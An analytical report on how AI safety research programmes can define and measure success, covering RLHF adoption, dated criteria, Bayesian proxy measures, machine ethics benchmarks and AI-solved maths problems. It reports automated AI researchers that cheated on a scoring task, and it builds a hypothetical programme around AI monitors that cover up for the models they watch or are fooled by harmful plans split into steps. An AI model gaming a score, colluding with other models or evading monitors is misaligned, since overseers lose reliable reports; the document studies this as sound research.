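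The people who build benchmarks often don't know whether anyone uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but wasn't sure whether anyone had adopted it. Those who worked in industry said that their companies based important decisions on internal tests, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, rather than on published benchmarks. The sample is very small, but these accounts suggest that a benchmark could be popular with researchers and still play no part in a company's decision to release a model.

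### A method that everyone adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be the most successful idea that AI safety researchers have had, if success is judged by adoption alone. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was first author on the 2017 paper that prototyped the method. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and the rest of the industry adopted it.

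The case that RLHF reduced risk starts with the problem of writing down human values as a formula for a machine to follow. Nobody could do this, and the problem once looked hopeless. RLHF let developers train on people's judgements instead. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* reports that Christiano has called it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of those problems is getting AI systems to debate each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes.

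RLHF also made models more useful, which gave companies a reason to adopt it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats this as an advantage. An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safer, and with RLHF the developer gained something instead. Even that favourable account says RLHF "probably won't scale".

Critics think this same usefulness is the problem. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety". Benchmark evidence partly fits this view. In Ren and colleagues' study, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how much people like a model's answers, had correlations of 78.7 and 62.1 percent with capability. Training a model to please people and training it to be more capable may be hard to separate.

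In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, partly by arguing that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning (training a model on examples of good answers) worked nearly as well. A commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra research investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. ChatGPT was clearly a success, but nobody knows how well a version without RLHF would have done.

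Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He said John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good". This seems quite likely, since companies had an obvious reason to want models that do what users ask. But if RLHF would have arrived at about the same time without safety researchers, they deserve little credit for making AI safer, just as they did little harm by speeding it up.

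The work was clearly good only if its safety benefits depended on those researchers more than its commercial benefits did. For example, they may have studied the method's flaws earlier than a product team would have. But Christiano acknowledged that most of the follow-up work to RLHF hadn't worked very well on GPT-3, so the early start may have achieved less than its supporters hoped. He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

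Counting the companies that use RLHF can't settle any of this, because both sides agree that nearly all of them do.

### Work that nobody uses

One reply is that a programme is right to pursue adoption, because work nobody uses changes nothing. Gleave (2025) goes further in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, arguing that safety techniques must be good enough to give a company a competitive advantage. AI companies in several countries now build advanced models, and people are only as safe as the least safe of those models.

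The reply is correct about programmes that need companies to act. A safe way for AI systems to bargain won't prevent any conflicts if no system uses it, and a programme can't excuse its lack of users by pointing to hidden failure elsewhere. But adoption can be necessary without being good evidence that an idea works, and it is weaker evidence when the idea is commercially appealing.

Suppose researchers propose 100 safety techniques, of which 50 reduce risk. Half of the techniques that reduce risk and half of those that don't also improve products, and companies adopt exactly those. They will adopt 25 techniques that reduce risk and 25 that don't, so an adopted technique is no more likely to work than one picked at random. If a company adopts a technique that costs money and delays a release, it needs some other reason. That may be regulation or public relations, but it may also be that the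 company's engineers tested the technique and found that it works. Adoption despite expense and delay is therefore usually better evidence that a technique works.

### Questions to ask about uptake

A programme can learn more from each case of uptake by asking four questions:

- Who adopted the work? A team that decides whether to release a model matters more than a press office that wants a good number for an announcement.
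- Which decision did they use it for? If no result could have delayed the release, the test made no difference to it.
- What did they change? Companies may keep a method's name and drop the part that made it safer, or build something new on it. In 2026 OpenAI was studying whether reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improves a model's behaviour more broadly, so a verdict on the RLHF of 2017 may not apply to what companies do now.
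- What would they have done otherwise? Without an answer, nobody can estimate the programme's counterfactual effect.

For CLR's research on the personas of language models, the follow-up work at OpenAI and Anthropic answers only the first question. To answer the second, CLR would need to know whether either company trained or tested a model differently as a result.

The last question is the hardest, because people who have adopted an idea may struggle to remember what they had planned before. A programme can make it easier by asking people about their plans early. For example, before CLR sends a company its requests on safe Pareto improvements, it could ask the engineers how they expect their systems to handle threats, and keep a dated record of the answers.

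## How can a programme say in advance what success would be?

A programme can also keep a dated record of its expectations. If the researchers write down at the start what would count as success, they can't later pick whichever results look good. What they should write depends on the kind of goal.

### Four kinds of goal

Some programmes aim to solve a stated problem, such as proving a theorem or building a machine with a particular property. They need to describe the problem precisely enough for an outsider to recognise a solution. A solution counts as success even if nobody uses it yet.

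Some programmes aim to have ideas and people ready when an opportunity comes, as neoliberal economists did for decades before governments took up their ideas. A year in which nobody takes up their ideas is therefore only weak evidence of failure. Such a programme can test its readiness with drills. For example, it could give its staff a mock request from a minister and see whether they can produce a workable draft law within a month. It should also name the kind of event it is waiting for, because otherwise it could wait indefinitely.

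A programme that wants to prevent a harm can define success by naming one route to the harm and a change that would block it. For example, an inspector could check that no AI company lets a model approve changes to its own security controls, but couldn't check "no AI takeover" in the same way. The programme can't use the absence of the harm as its criterion, because even a century without it would be very weak evidence that the programme had worked.

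The fourth kind of goal is to find out whether a concern is real, and a well-supported "no" is as much a success as a "yes". Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, speculated that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The worry proved unfounded, as the think tank Convergence Analysis notes in *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (2024), but it was still well worth checking.

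A negative answer is only well supported if the study would probably have found a problem that was there. Suppose researchers think there is a 30 percent chance that a concern is real. Their study would detect a real problem 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time if there were none. If they find nothing, the chance that the concern is real falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 4.5 percent

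If a study would detect a real problem only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that a problem exists only to about 28 percent. The team could still truthfully write "we found no evidence of a problem", just as a team with a more sensitive study could. So researchers should decide beforehand how small a problem their study must be able to detect, and plant a known problem of that size to check that it can.

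Researchers also have an incentive not to show that their concern is unfounded, because doing so may put them out of work. A funder could promise them another year's money whatever they find.

### Working backwards

A theory of change is easier to check if researchers build it backwards from the goal. They ask what would have to happen just before the goal, then what would have to happen before that, until they reach something they could begin next month. Researchers who start from the present tend to list the work they already enjoy and hope it leads to the goal.

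For each step, they write down four things:

- a sign that an outsider could observe
- a date by which they expect to see it
- a condition that would make the whole plan worthless
- what would probably happen without the programme

A step that misses its date may only need more time, but if the "worthless" condition holds, finishing the other steps would achieve nothing. The last item is a first estimate of the programme's counterfactual effect, and it is more believable if the researchers write it before they have results to defend.

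### An invented example

The following programme is hypothetical. In January 2027, five researchers begin to worry that AI monitors, which companies use to watch other AI models for bad behaviour, might cover up for the models they watch.

In one example, the first draft of an aim is "to help keep AI oversight trustworthy", which almost any AI safety paper could claim to do. The second draft, "to reduce the risk that AI monitors cover up for other models", specifies the harm but gives no way to recognise a reduction. In the third draft, outside testers secretly plant serious misbehaviour at the five largest AI companies, and the aim is for the monitors at three of them to report at least 95 percent of it by the end of 2032.

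They then work backwards from that result:

| Step | Observable sign | Date | The plan is worthless if | Without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors report misbehaviour | Three of the five companies reach 95 percent in the outside test | End of 2032 | Models can tell planted cases from real ones | Companies probably reach about 80 percent |
| Companies use the method | Two companies have written rules that delay a release if its monitor fails | End of 2030 | Companies have stopped using AI monitors | One company might have such a rule by 2032 |
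| A method reduces cover-ups | Cover-ups fall by half in models the researchers didn't use to develop it | End of 2029 | Any effective method makes monitors miss more misbehaviour overall | Company researchers find a method about a year later |
| Researchers learn whether cover-ups happen | A test that catches nine out of ten deliberately dishonest monitors gives a clear result on ordinary ones | Mid-2028 | Monitors cover up in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | Somebody else runs a similar test by mid-2030 |

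If monitors hardly ever cover up, the researchers publish that result and abandon the other three steps. This counts as success because they have found out whether the concern was real, and companies learn the answer about two years earlier than they otherwise would.

The researchers also write down how likely they think each step is if the earlier ones succeed. They guess a 50 percent chance that cover-ups are common enough to matter, 40 percent that they find a method, 30 percent that companies adopt it and 50 percent that it then works well enough. The chance of completing the plan is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3 percent. The plan may still be worth funding, but a donor who had heard only the first draft of the aim would not have known the chance was so low.

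These guesses could be badly wrong. Still, a critic can now dispute a particular number, and the researchers can see that adoption is their weakest step. Before spending eighteen months on a method, they could ask the companies what evidence would persuade them to delay a release.

### Machine ethics and its disputed goal

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher who helped found machine ethics, wrote early on that the field's ultimate goal was "to create autonomous ethical machines" (quoted in van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*). This goal does not fully state the problem, because it leaves open what would make a machine ethical.

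Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in *Machine Ethics* that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. In one, a robot watched conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser, and could warn the adviser that the patient had reacted badly to a medicine before. These robots arguably met the goal of building a machine that takes at least one moral consideration into account, but they were far from meeting the goal of building one that a hospital could rely on.

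Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson proposed a more definite criterion, an "ethical Turing test". A panel of ethicists reviews a machine's decisions, and the machine passes if a significant number of them would have decided the same way. In a trial with five ethicists, agreement ranged from 75 to 100 percent. The most disputed cases were about whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision on treatment or try to change it.

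One strength of this test is that a machine could fail it. But "a significant number" is too vague to be a pass mark, and somebody has to choose the panel. Other researchers object that the test covers only a machine's decisions, not the reasoning behind them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked a more basic question, which is whether anyone has a good reason to build such machines. They considered the reasons that machine ethicists had given and rejected all of them, including these:

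- **Moral machines are inevitable.** Robots will certainly work in hospitals, but a machine can work in a life-and-death setting without making moral decisions. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the human operator.
- **They will prevent harm.** Lawnmowers are dangerous too, and manufacturers deal with that by fitting guards.
- **The public will trust them.** Machine ethicists also argue that robots need ethics because they are becoming too complex to predict, and it is inconsistent to expect people to trust an unpredictable machine.
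- **They will reason better than people.** Nobody could confirm this without already knowing the moral truth.
- **Building them will teach us about human morality.** Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually make moral decisions.

They concluded that machine ethicists now had to give better reasons, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

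According to the lawnmower argument, if a care robot with ethical reasoning never hurts anyone, this is no achievement for machine ethics if ordinary safety engineering would have produced the same record. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is sometimes not enough. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't try to pull you out either. A robot nurse with too little medicine has to choose which patients to treat, and a robot that considers only safety might override a patient's decision not to take a drug. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, and they want people to ask which machines need ethics, and where, instead of arguing for or against ethics in all machines.

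This seems right, and it suggests a fairer criterion. Researchers could put a robot with ethical reasoning and one that is merely safe through the same situations and see whether the first does better, though they would still need to agree on what "better" means.

Eight machine ethicists and commentators also answered the critique together. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, each author or pair of authors replies separately, and their aims correspond roughly to all four kinds of goal:

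- The Andersons are developing principles that ensure autonomous systems behave ethically, which is closest to solving a stated problem.
- Erica Neely wants to consider the ethical questions before the technology is in full use, so that people are ready for it.
- Adam Poulsen thinks that care robots could prevent psychological harm by respecting each patient's values.
- Alan Winfield wants to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, and remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

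The critique is least damaging to Winfield, because a convincing "no" would answer the question. Winfield also agreed that machines with explicit ethical reasoning are not inevitable, but thought the call for a moratorium was premature because nobody had begun to develop them commercially.

Poulsen objected that preventing harm is a reason for the research, not its goal. The distinction is fair but doesn't help much in judging success, because researchers who build a moral machine to prevent harm will have gained very little if it prevents none, even though they reached their goal.

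#### Can anyone measure a machine's ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that it is impossible to build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Some researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas as such a benchmark. In a well-known pair of dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you act. In one, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would act in both cases because five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because that uses a person merely as a means.

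Philosophers use such cases to bring out disagreements between theories, but a benchmark needs an answer key, so whoever writes it has to take a side. According to LaCroix and Luccioni, people who build these benchmarks implicitly assume moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts, without justifying it. The two researchers would rather ask which values a system follows, and whose they are.

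Formosa and Ryan point out that people agree on some things, for example that killing for fun is wrong. They also note that medicine has widely accepted ethical principles. This much agreement is probably enough for a test that rejects terrible systems, but it helps much less in ranking two systems that both pass.

A programme can avoid some disputes about whether it has succeeded by writing the disputed assumption into its criterion. For example, it could replace "the robot makes ethical decisions" with "the robot agrees with this hospital's ethics committee in 90 percent of its past cases". The committee may be wrong, but everyone knows whose judgement the robot has to match.

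Researchers now face the same problem with language models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' ethical competence. They warn that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios, which may not be enough for real use. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities also found, in a paper in *Nature*, that current methods do not prove moral competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the paper sets out a roadmap for tests that would.

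#### The comparison with AI alignment

*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes machine ethicists, who try to build ethical theories into AI, from alignment researchers, who try to make AI behave as people intend. The two goals can conflict. A robot that obeys its owner's request to help cheat a neighbour, for example, behaves as its owner intended but not ethically.

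Alignment researchers often avoid choosing a moral theory by aiming at values that many people share. They then have to decide whose values to include and account for changes in those values. Alignment's methods, especially RLHF, are more widely adopted, but Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour. Each field could report steady progress by its own criterion without settling which criterion matters more.

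### Theories of victory

People who work on AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that control AI) have also had trouble defining success. In a review of its work in 2024, Convergence Analysis said that the field lacked stated "theories of victory" and that long-term planning was hard without clear success criteria.

A theory of victory describes a desired end state and a strategy for reaching it. It resembles a theory of change, but Convergence Analysis sets strict conditions for both parts. In the end state, the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI must be negligible for a very long time, and humanity must still be free to choose its future. The strategy must be plausible and must set out what people should do, so hoping that a technical barrier turns up by luck doesn't qualify. The theory should also work in different scenarios.

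Convergence Analysis suggests as a criterion an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk is the same every year, an expected time of 1,000 years means about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). For an expected time of 500 years, the chance is about 18 percent. Few people would call either figure negligible. An advantage of putting a number in a criterion is that readers can work out what it implies and ask for a stricter one.

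The think tank discussed three theories of victory:

- an international moratorium on AI development beyond some threshold
- a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with the power to enforce safety
- "defensive acceleration", in which governments and developers give priority to defensive technologies so that they stay ahead of offensive ones

The reported lack of stated theories is a judgement from people in the field, not a survey result. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* does give a theory for each of 15 perspectives, and *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine broad visions. An organisation would still have to say which one it is working towards.

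Convergence Analysis didn't choose between its three end states. Its review lists 20 articles, more than 184,000 views on TikTok and recommendations that were included in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Inclusion in the code is real uptake, but it is hard to tell from the review which end state it brings closer.

A programme can have good reasons not to choose a single end state. Convergence Analysis suggests that people without a clear favourite might prefer actions that support several theories. Delaney and colleagues give the example of better cybersecurity at AI developers, which is desirable in almost all of their nine visions. Increasing the United States' lead over China looks less valuable in visions that involve preserving an international balance of power. A group working on cybersecurity can therefore probably write good criteria without settling on an end state,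 but a group that wants to extend the American lead needs to specify what end state the lead is meant to achieve.

### Changing the criteria openly

Fixed criteria can discourage exploratory work. A researcher who must promise a particular result by 2029 may promise only something easy, or may ignore a more important discovery in 2028. MIRI, for example, wanted its donors to allow for unusual projects.

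Exploration can have its own criteria for success, though. A programme could give two people six months to look for promising questions and ask them to report everything they tried, including dead ends. They would succeed if they gave good reasons to pursue or drop a question, and they wouldn't have to promise any particular discovery in advance.

Programmes can revise their criteria openly by keeping the old version public, dating the new one, explaining the change and stating whether they had already seen the results when they made it. At the next review, they report against both versions.

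Suppose the invented monitoring group finds in 2028 that monitors almost never cover up, but that models can fool them by splitting a harmful plan into innocent-looking steps. The group should record that it has answered its original question and write a new plan for the new problem. If instead its method reduces cover-ups by 20 percent when the target was 50, the group has missed its target, even if it then lowers the target to 20. It can still argue that a 20 percent reduction is useful, but readers will know that it changed the target after seeing the result.

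Researchers can plan some revisions from the start. Convergence Analysis recommends conditional plans, which pair each scenario with its own end state and strategy. Delaney and colleagues list "cruxes", the uncertainties that should determine the choice between visions, such as the pace of AI progress. The monitoring group might write that if companies begin replacing their monitors every few months, it will switch from developing a method for particular models to developing a test that companies can rerun on each new one. It could also add a rule for stopping if neither approach works.

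A funder can then read the history of changes. Revisions that follow new evidence are a good sign, even if there are many. If the targets keep getting easier shortly before each deadline, the funder should worry.

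## What can be measured on the way to a distant goal?

A programme with good criteria may still have to wait years to find out whether it has met them. Until then it depends on proxy measures. A reviewer can judge a proxy measure by asking how much more likely its result is if the programme is on track than if it isn't.

### A test for proxy measures

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a programme is on track. The programme then gets a paper into a leading conference. The funder guesses that a programme on track would have a 0.6 chance of doing this, and one off track would have a 0.4 chance. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the programme is on track rises to

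(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 39 percent

Now suppose that engineers at an AI company use the programme's theory to find a serious fault they had missed. A programme on track again has a 0.6 chance of achieving this, but one off track has only a 0.1 chance. The result is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72 percent

The ratio between the two chances, 1.5 for the paper and 6 for the fault, determines how far the funder's opinion should move. It would take between four and five independent signs like the paper to move that opinion as far as the fault does, and signs are often not independent. A paper, a talk about it and an interview about the talk are closer to one sign than three.

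Researchers who propose a measure of success usually consider how likely a successful programme is to meet it, but forget to consider how likely an unsuccessful one is to meet it too. For example, they correctly expect a successful programme to publish papers and run popular workshops, but many unsuccessful programmes also do both.

A missing sign is also evidence. If the engineers find no fault, the chance that the programme is on track falls from 30 to 16 percent. A funder who counts only favourable evidence will become too confident in almost any programme.

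### Goodhart's law

These ratios hold only while nobody has much reason to produce the sign for its own sake. Suppose the funder announces that it will renew grants for programmes whose theories help companies find faults. Programmes that are off track start looking for trivial faults, and their chance of finding one rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance for programmes on track rises only from 0.6 to 0.7, because they were already doing the work. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.4, and a reported fault now raises the funder's estimate that a programme is on track from 30 to only 37.5 percent. This is Goodhart's law in terms of Bayes' rule, since the reward mostly increases the chance of seeing the sign when a programme is off track.

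Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports progress on the problem of having a weak AI model teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, reached 0.97 after five more days.

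The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the copies had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized commercial model. Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so this result may reflect the limits of the trial more than those of the method. Some of the copies cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore its teacher. The human researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

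In a later experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game. Their automated researchers tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, under these rules:

- Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.6.
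- The automated researchers never saw one further benchmark, which tested whether the improvement was real.
- They had to write up each method before seeing its results, and couldn't change the write-up afterwards.
- Another AI model read the code and rejected methods that used test data.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

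A small research programme could copy the hidden benchmark. Each year, an outsider could pick a question its researchers haven't prepared for and ask them to answer it with their theory.

### Searching for signals and heating plasma

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has never found a signal, but its researchers can estimate how much of the search they have done. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) estimates this for radio searches. It describes the search as a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for the transmitter's position in space, and one each for the search's sensitivity and the signal's frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and repetition rate.

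They set limits on each dimension. For example, they counted only transmitters up to about as far away as the centre of the Galaxy, and only signals that repeat at least once a year. Then they added up the volumes that past searches had covered and divided the total by the volume of the whole haystack, which gave 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸. The same fraction of the Earth's oceans would be about 8,000 litres, somewhere between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool.

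Finding no signal in nearly sixty years does not show that there were none to find. Even if a million billion detectable signals had been scattered evenly through the search space, the searches would have had only about a 0.6 percent chance of finding one.

The fraction depends heavily on the limits, though. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports an earlier estimate of 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether a transmitter lasts for 100 years or 3 billion. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) criticises the haystack for giving unlikely places as much weight as likely ones. A team could therefore raise its coverage by searching wherever searching is easy. Coverage is a useful measure of how much people have searched, but it can't show how close they are to a detection.

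Fusion researchers heat a gas until it becomes a plasma and its nuclei fuse and release energy. The *triple product* is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its energy. Physicists can calculate what combination of these a device needs to release as much energy as it takes in, which gives researchers a threshold to aim for. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) uses the triple product to compare many kinds of experiment.

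The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, passed breakeven in December 2022, when fusion released 1.5 times the energy that the lasers delivered. By April 2025 the figure was 4.13. In an update, Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain where the triple product misleads:

- A high density can make up for a short holding time, but nothing can make up for the wrong temperature. An experiment called MagLIF reached a triple product that looks like breakeven on a chart, but its fuel was at 2.6 kiloelectronvolts and the breakeven line assumes about 20.
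- The tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device) with the record triple product, set in 1996, isn't the one that came closest to breakeven. A different tokamak did that in 1997.
- Once laser-compressed fuel ignites, it blows itself apart sooner, so the triple product falls in the best shots. From then on, researchers have to measure the energy gain directly.

They had also warned in 2021 that reaching the threshold was only one of many equally important factors in whether a design could become a commercial power plant. Even so, the triple product is a far better measure of progress than a paper count, because a physical theory connects it to the goal and researchers can use that theory to tell when to stop using the measure.

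### Why conceptual research lacks a map and a threshold

SETI researchers know what properties a radio signal can have, so they can list the dimensions of the space they search, and fusion researchers have equations to work from. But someone who asks what it means for an AI system to have a goal can't list the possible answers or say how good an answer would have to be to make a system safe.

MIRI described this kind of work in 2018 as "deconfusion", meaning progress towards being able to think about a topic without "accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example was the question of what happens if 8 plus infinity is still infinity and you subtract infinity from both sides. In 1700 the best mathematicians were confused about such questions, and today a student can learn concepts that clear them up. But nobody in 1700 could have said that mathematicians were 40 percent of the way there, because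 they would have needed the later concepts to judge how much work remained.

MIRI admitted that people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. It was still optimistic, and wrote that none of its researchers expected the new work to die soon. About two years later, it had become pessimistic about its own research directions. This is only one case, but it suggests that researchers are only slightly more likely to be excited about work that will succeed than about work that will fail.

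*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the last step, whether the work helps to make a vastly superhuman AI system safe, is much harder to check than in other fields. Other researchers can still tell whether a proof is correct, or whether a tool does its job under the assumptions of its own subfield. That seems right, and a programme should measure those things, but it shouldn't present them as evidence about the last step.

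### Measures that conceptual researchers can use

Progress on a list of open problems is probably the easiest measure to check, provided the programme publishes the list before solving anything on it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a list whose problems are also sorted in advance by significance, based on mathematicians' opinions. Without such a ranking, a group can work through the easy problems and report many successes. A reported success may also turn out to be an old result. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how two enthusiasts announced at Christmas 2025 that an AI model had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. The worst failure is to list the wrong problems, since a programme could solve them all and be no nearer its goal.

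Programmes can also keep a record of objections they have answered. But they choose the objections and judge their own answers, and a critic who stops replying may have lost interest. The record is better evidence if a critic writes down beforehand what would change their mind, and later agrees that it has happened.

If a programme claims to have made a question precise, the best check is whether other people can use the new version without help. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to explain his understanding of electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later put into three lines that any physicist could apply. A programme could give its definition of "goal" to ten outsiders, show them some unfamiliar AI systems and see whether they agree on which ones have goals. This check can't show that the programme chose the right question, because the outsiders may all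 agree when using a definition that misses what makes goals dangerous.

A confirmed prediction is strong evidence for a theory if rival theories predicted something else, but almost no evidence if they all predicted the same result. Failed predictions are harder to interpret, because a better theory can predict worse than its rivals for a long time. *Terence Tao*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician, gives Copernicus as an example. He was right to put the Sun at the centre, but he gave the planets circular orbits, and the predictions became very accurate only after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. A funder who judged theories only by their predictions would have stopped funding Copernicus, but anyone whose predictions keep failing can use the same example to defend their work.

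Another sign of progress is that other researchers build on a result. The first paper on AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers, started a new subfield. This shows that the paper influenced other researchers, but not whether AI control will prevent a catastrophe. A small community can also spend years on follow-up work that interests only its members, which *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* compares to going down a rabbit-hole. Follow-up work is better evidence when it comes from people with different aims, such as an economist who uses a result on AI bargaining to study wage negotiations.

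Decisions that changed because of the research are the closest of these measures to the goal. But they are rare, and companies may credit research for something they had already decided to do. The new decision may also be worse than the old one.

### When AI solves the problems

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems, which made lists of solved problems much harder to interpret. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. The same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. In November, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that was produced with the model Claude and runs to about 250,000 pages.

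A solved problem is weaker evidence of a group's skill than it was before AI tools. Suppose a strong group once had a 0.3 chance of solving a certain hard problem within three years, and a weak group had a 0.03 chance. An evaluator who thought a group was 30 percent likely to be strong would have raised that estimate to 81 percent after the group solved the problem. If AI tools raise the chances to 0.4 and 0.2, a solution raises the estimate only to 46 percent.

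These invented numbers illustrate a real change. Liam Price, who dropped out of college, has helped to solve several Erdős problems with AI and says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen over a long career, has stopped trying because he no longer sees the point.

A programme may also get a result without the understanding it was expected to bring. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a proof that a machine can check step by step from one that people can grasp and use. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a very long proof without first seeing why the theorem was true. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and supplied both a machine-checked proof and a written one. De Toffoli and Duede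 called this an answer that might not yet be a solution, since it was unclear whether mathematicians could learn much from it. In an October lecture quoted in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Terence Tao said that more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harmful to mathematics.

Understanding matters even more in conceptual research, where it is often the whole point. MIRI worked on its puzzles about self-reasoning machines because it hoped that solving them would leave people less confused, not because it expected to install the solutions in an AI system. A correct proof of 100,000 lines that nobody can follow would count as solving a puzzle but leave everyone as confused as before.

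However, mathematicians can come to understand a result quickly. Nine of them commented on the unit distance result and presented a simpler human version of it. Others improved on it within weeks, and four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. A programme could make understanding its milestone, and count a problem as solved only when its researchers can explain the solution and apply it to a new case. This milestone won't restore the old evidence about skill for long, since De Toffoli and Duede expect future AI systems to produce proofs that people can understand.

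Stating good problems may have become more valuable. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to keep track of Erdős's problems, mainly for his own use, and worked out sensible versions of the unclear ones. AI companies later began using the list as a benchmark and spent far more effort on it than Bloom could have paid for. A small AI safety programme that turned its confusions into equally clear problems might get similar help. It could measure its progress by how many of its problems a stranger or an AI system can attempt without asking what they mean.

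### The dispute over a rising number

Anthropic's Sam Marks wanted at least one part of alignment research to have a number that everyone tries to raise. Alignment auditing means investigating an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, and Anthropic ran one in which four teams tried to find it. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks proposed making an AI agent the auditor and counting a new tool as progress if it helped the agent find the hidden aim more often across a standard set of such models.

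Marks argued that without a measure like this, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which research approaches are working, and a few prominent people end up setting the field's direction. People who design neural networks don't have these problems, because they agree on what they want to improve.

In the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, arguing that great science produces new concepts, which people can't score on the old scale. If physicists had picked a number to raise after Galileo, he said, they would have missed most later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He thought bad measures were worse than none because they mislead people. He called not knowing which bets are succeeding "just the correct epistemic state to be in" for a field this confusing, and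 was happy for junior researchers to disagree and follow their own bets.

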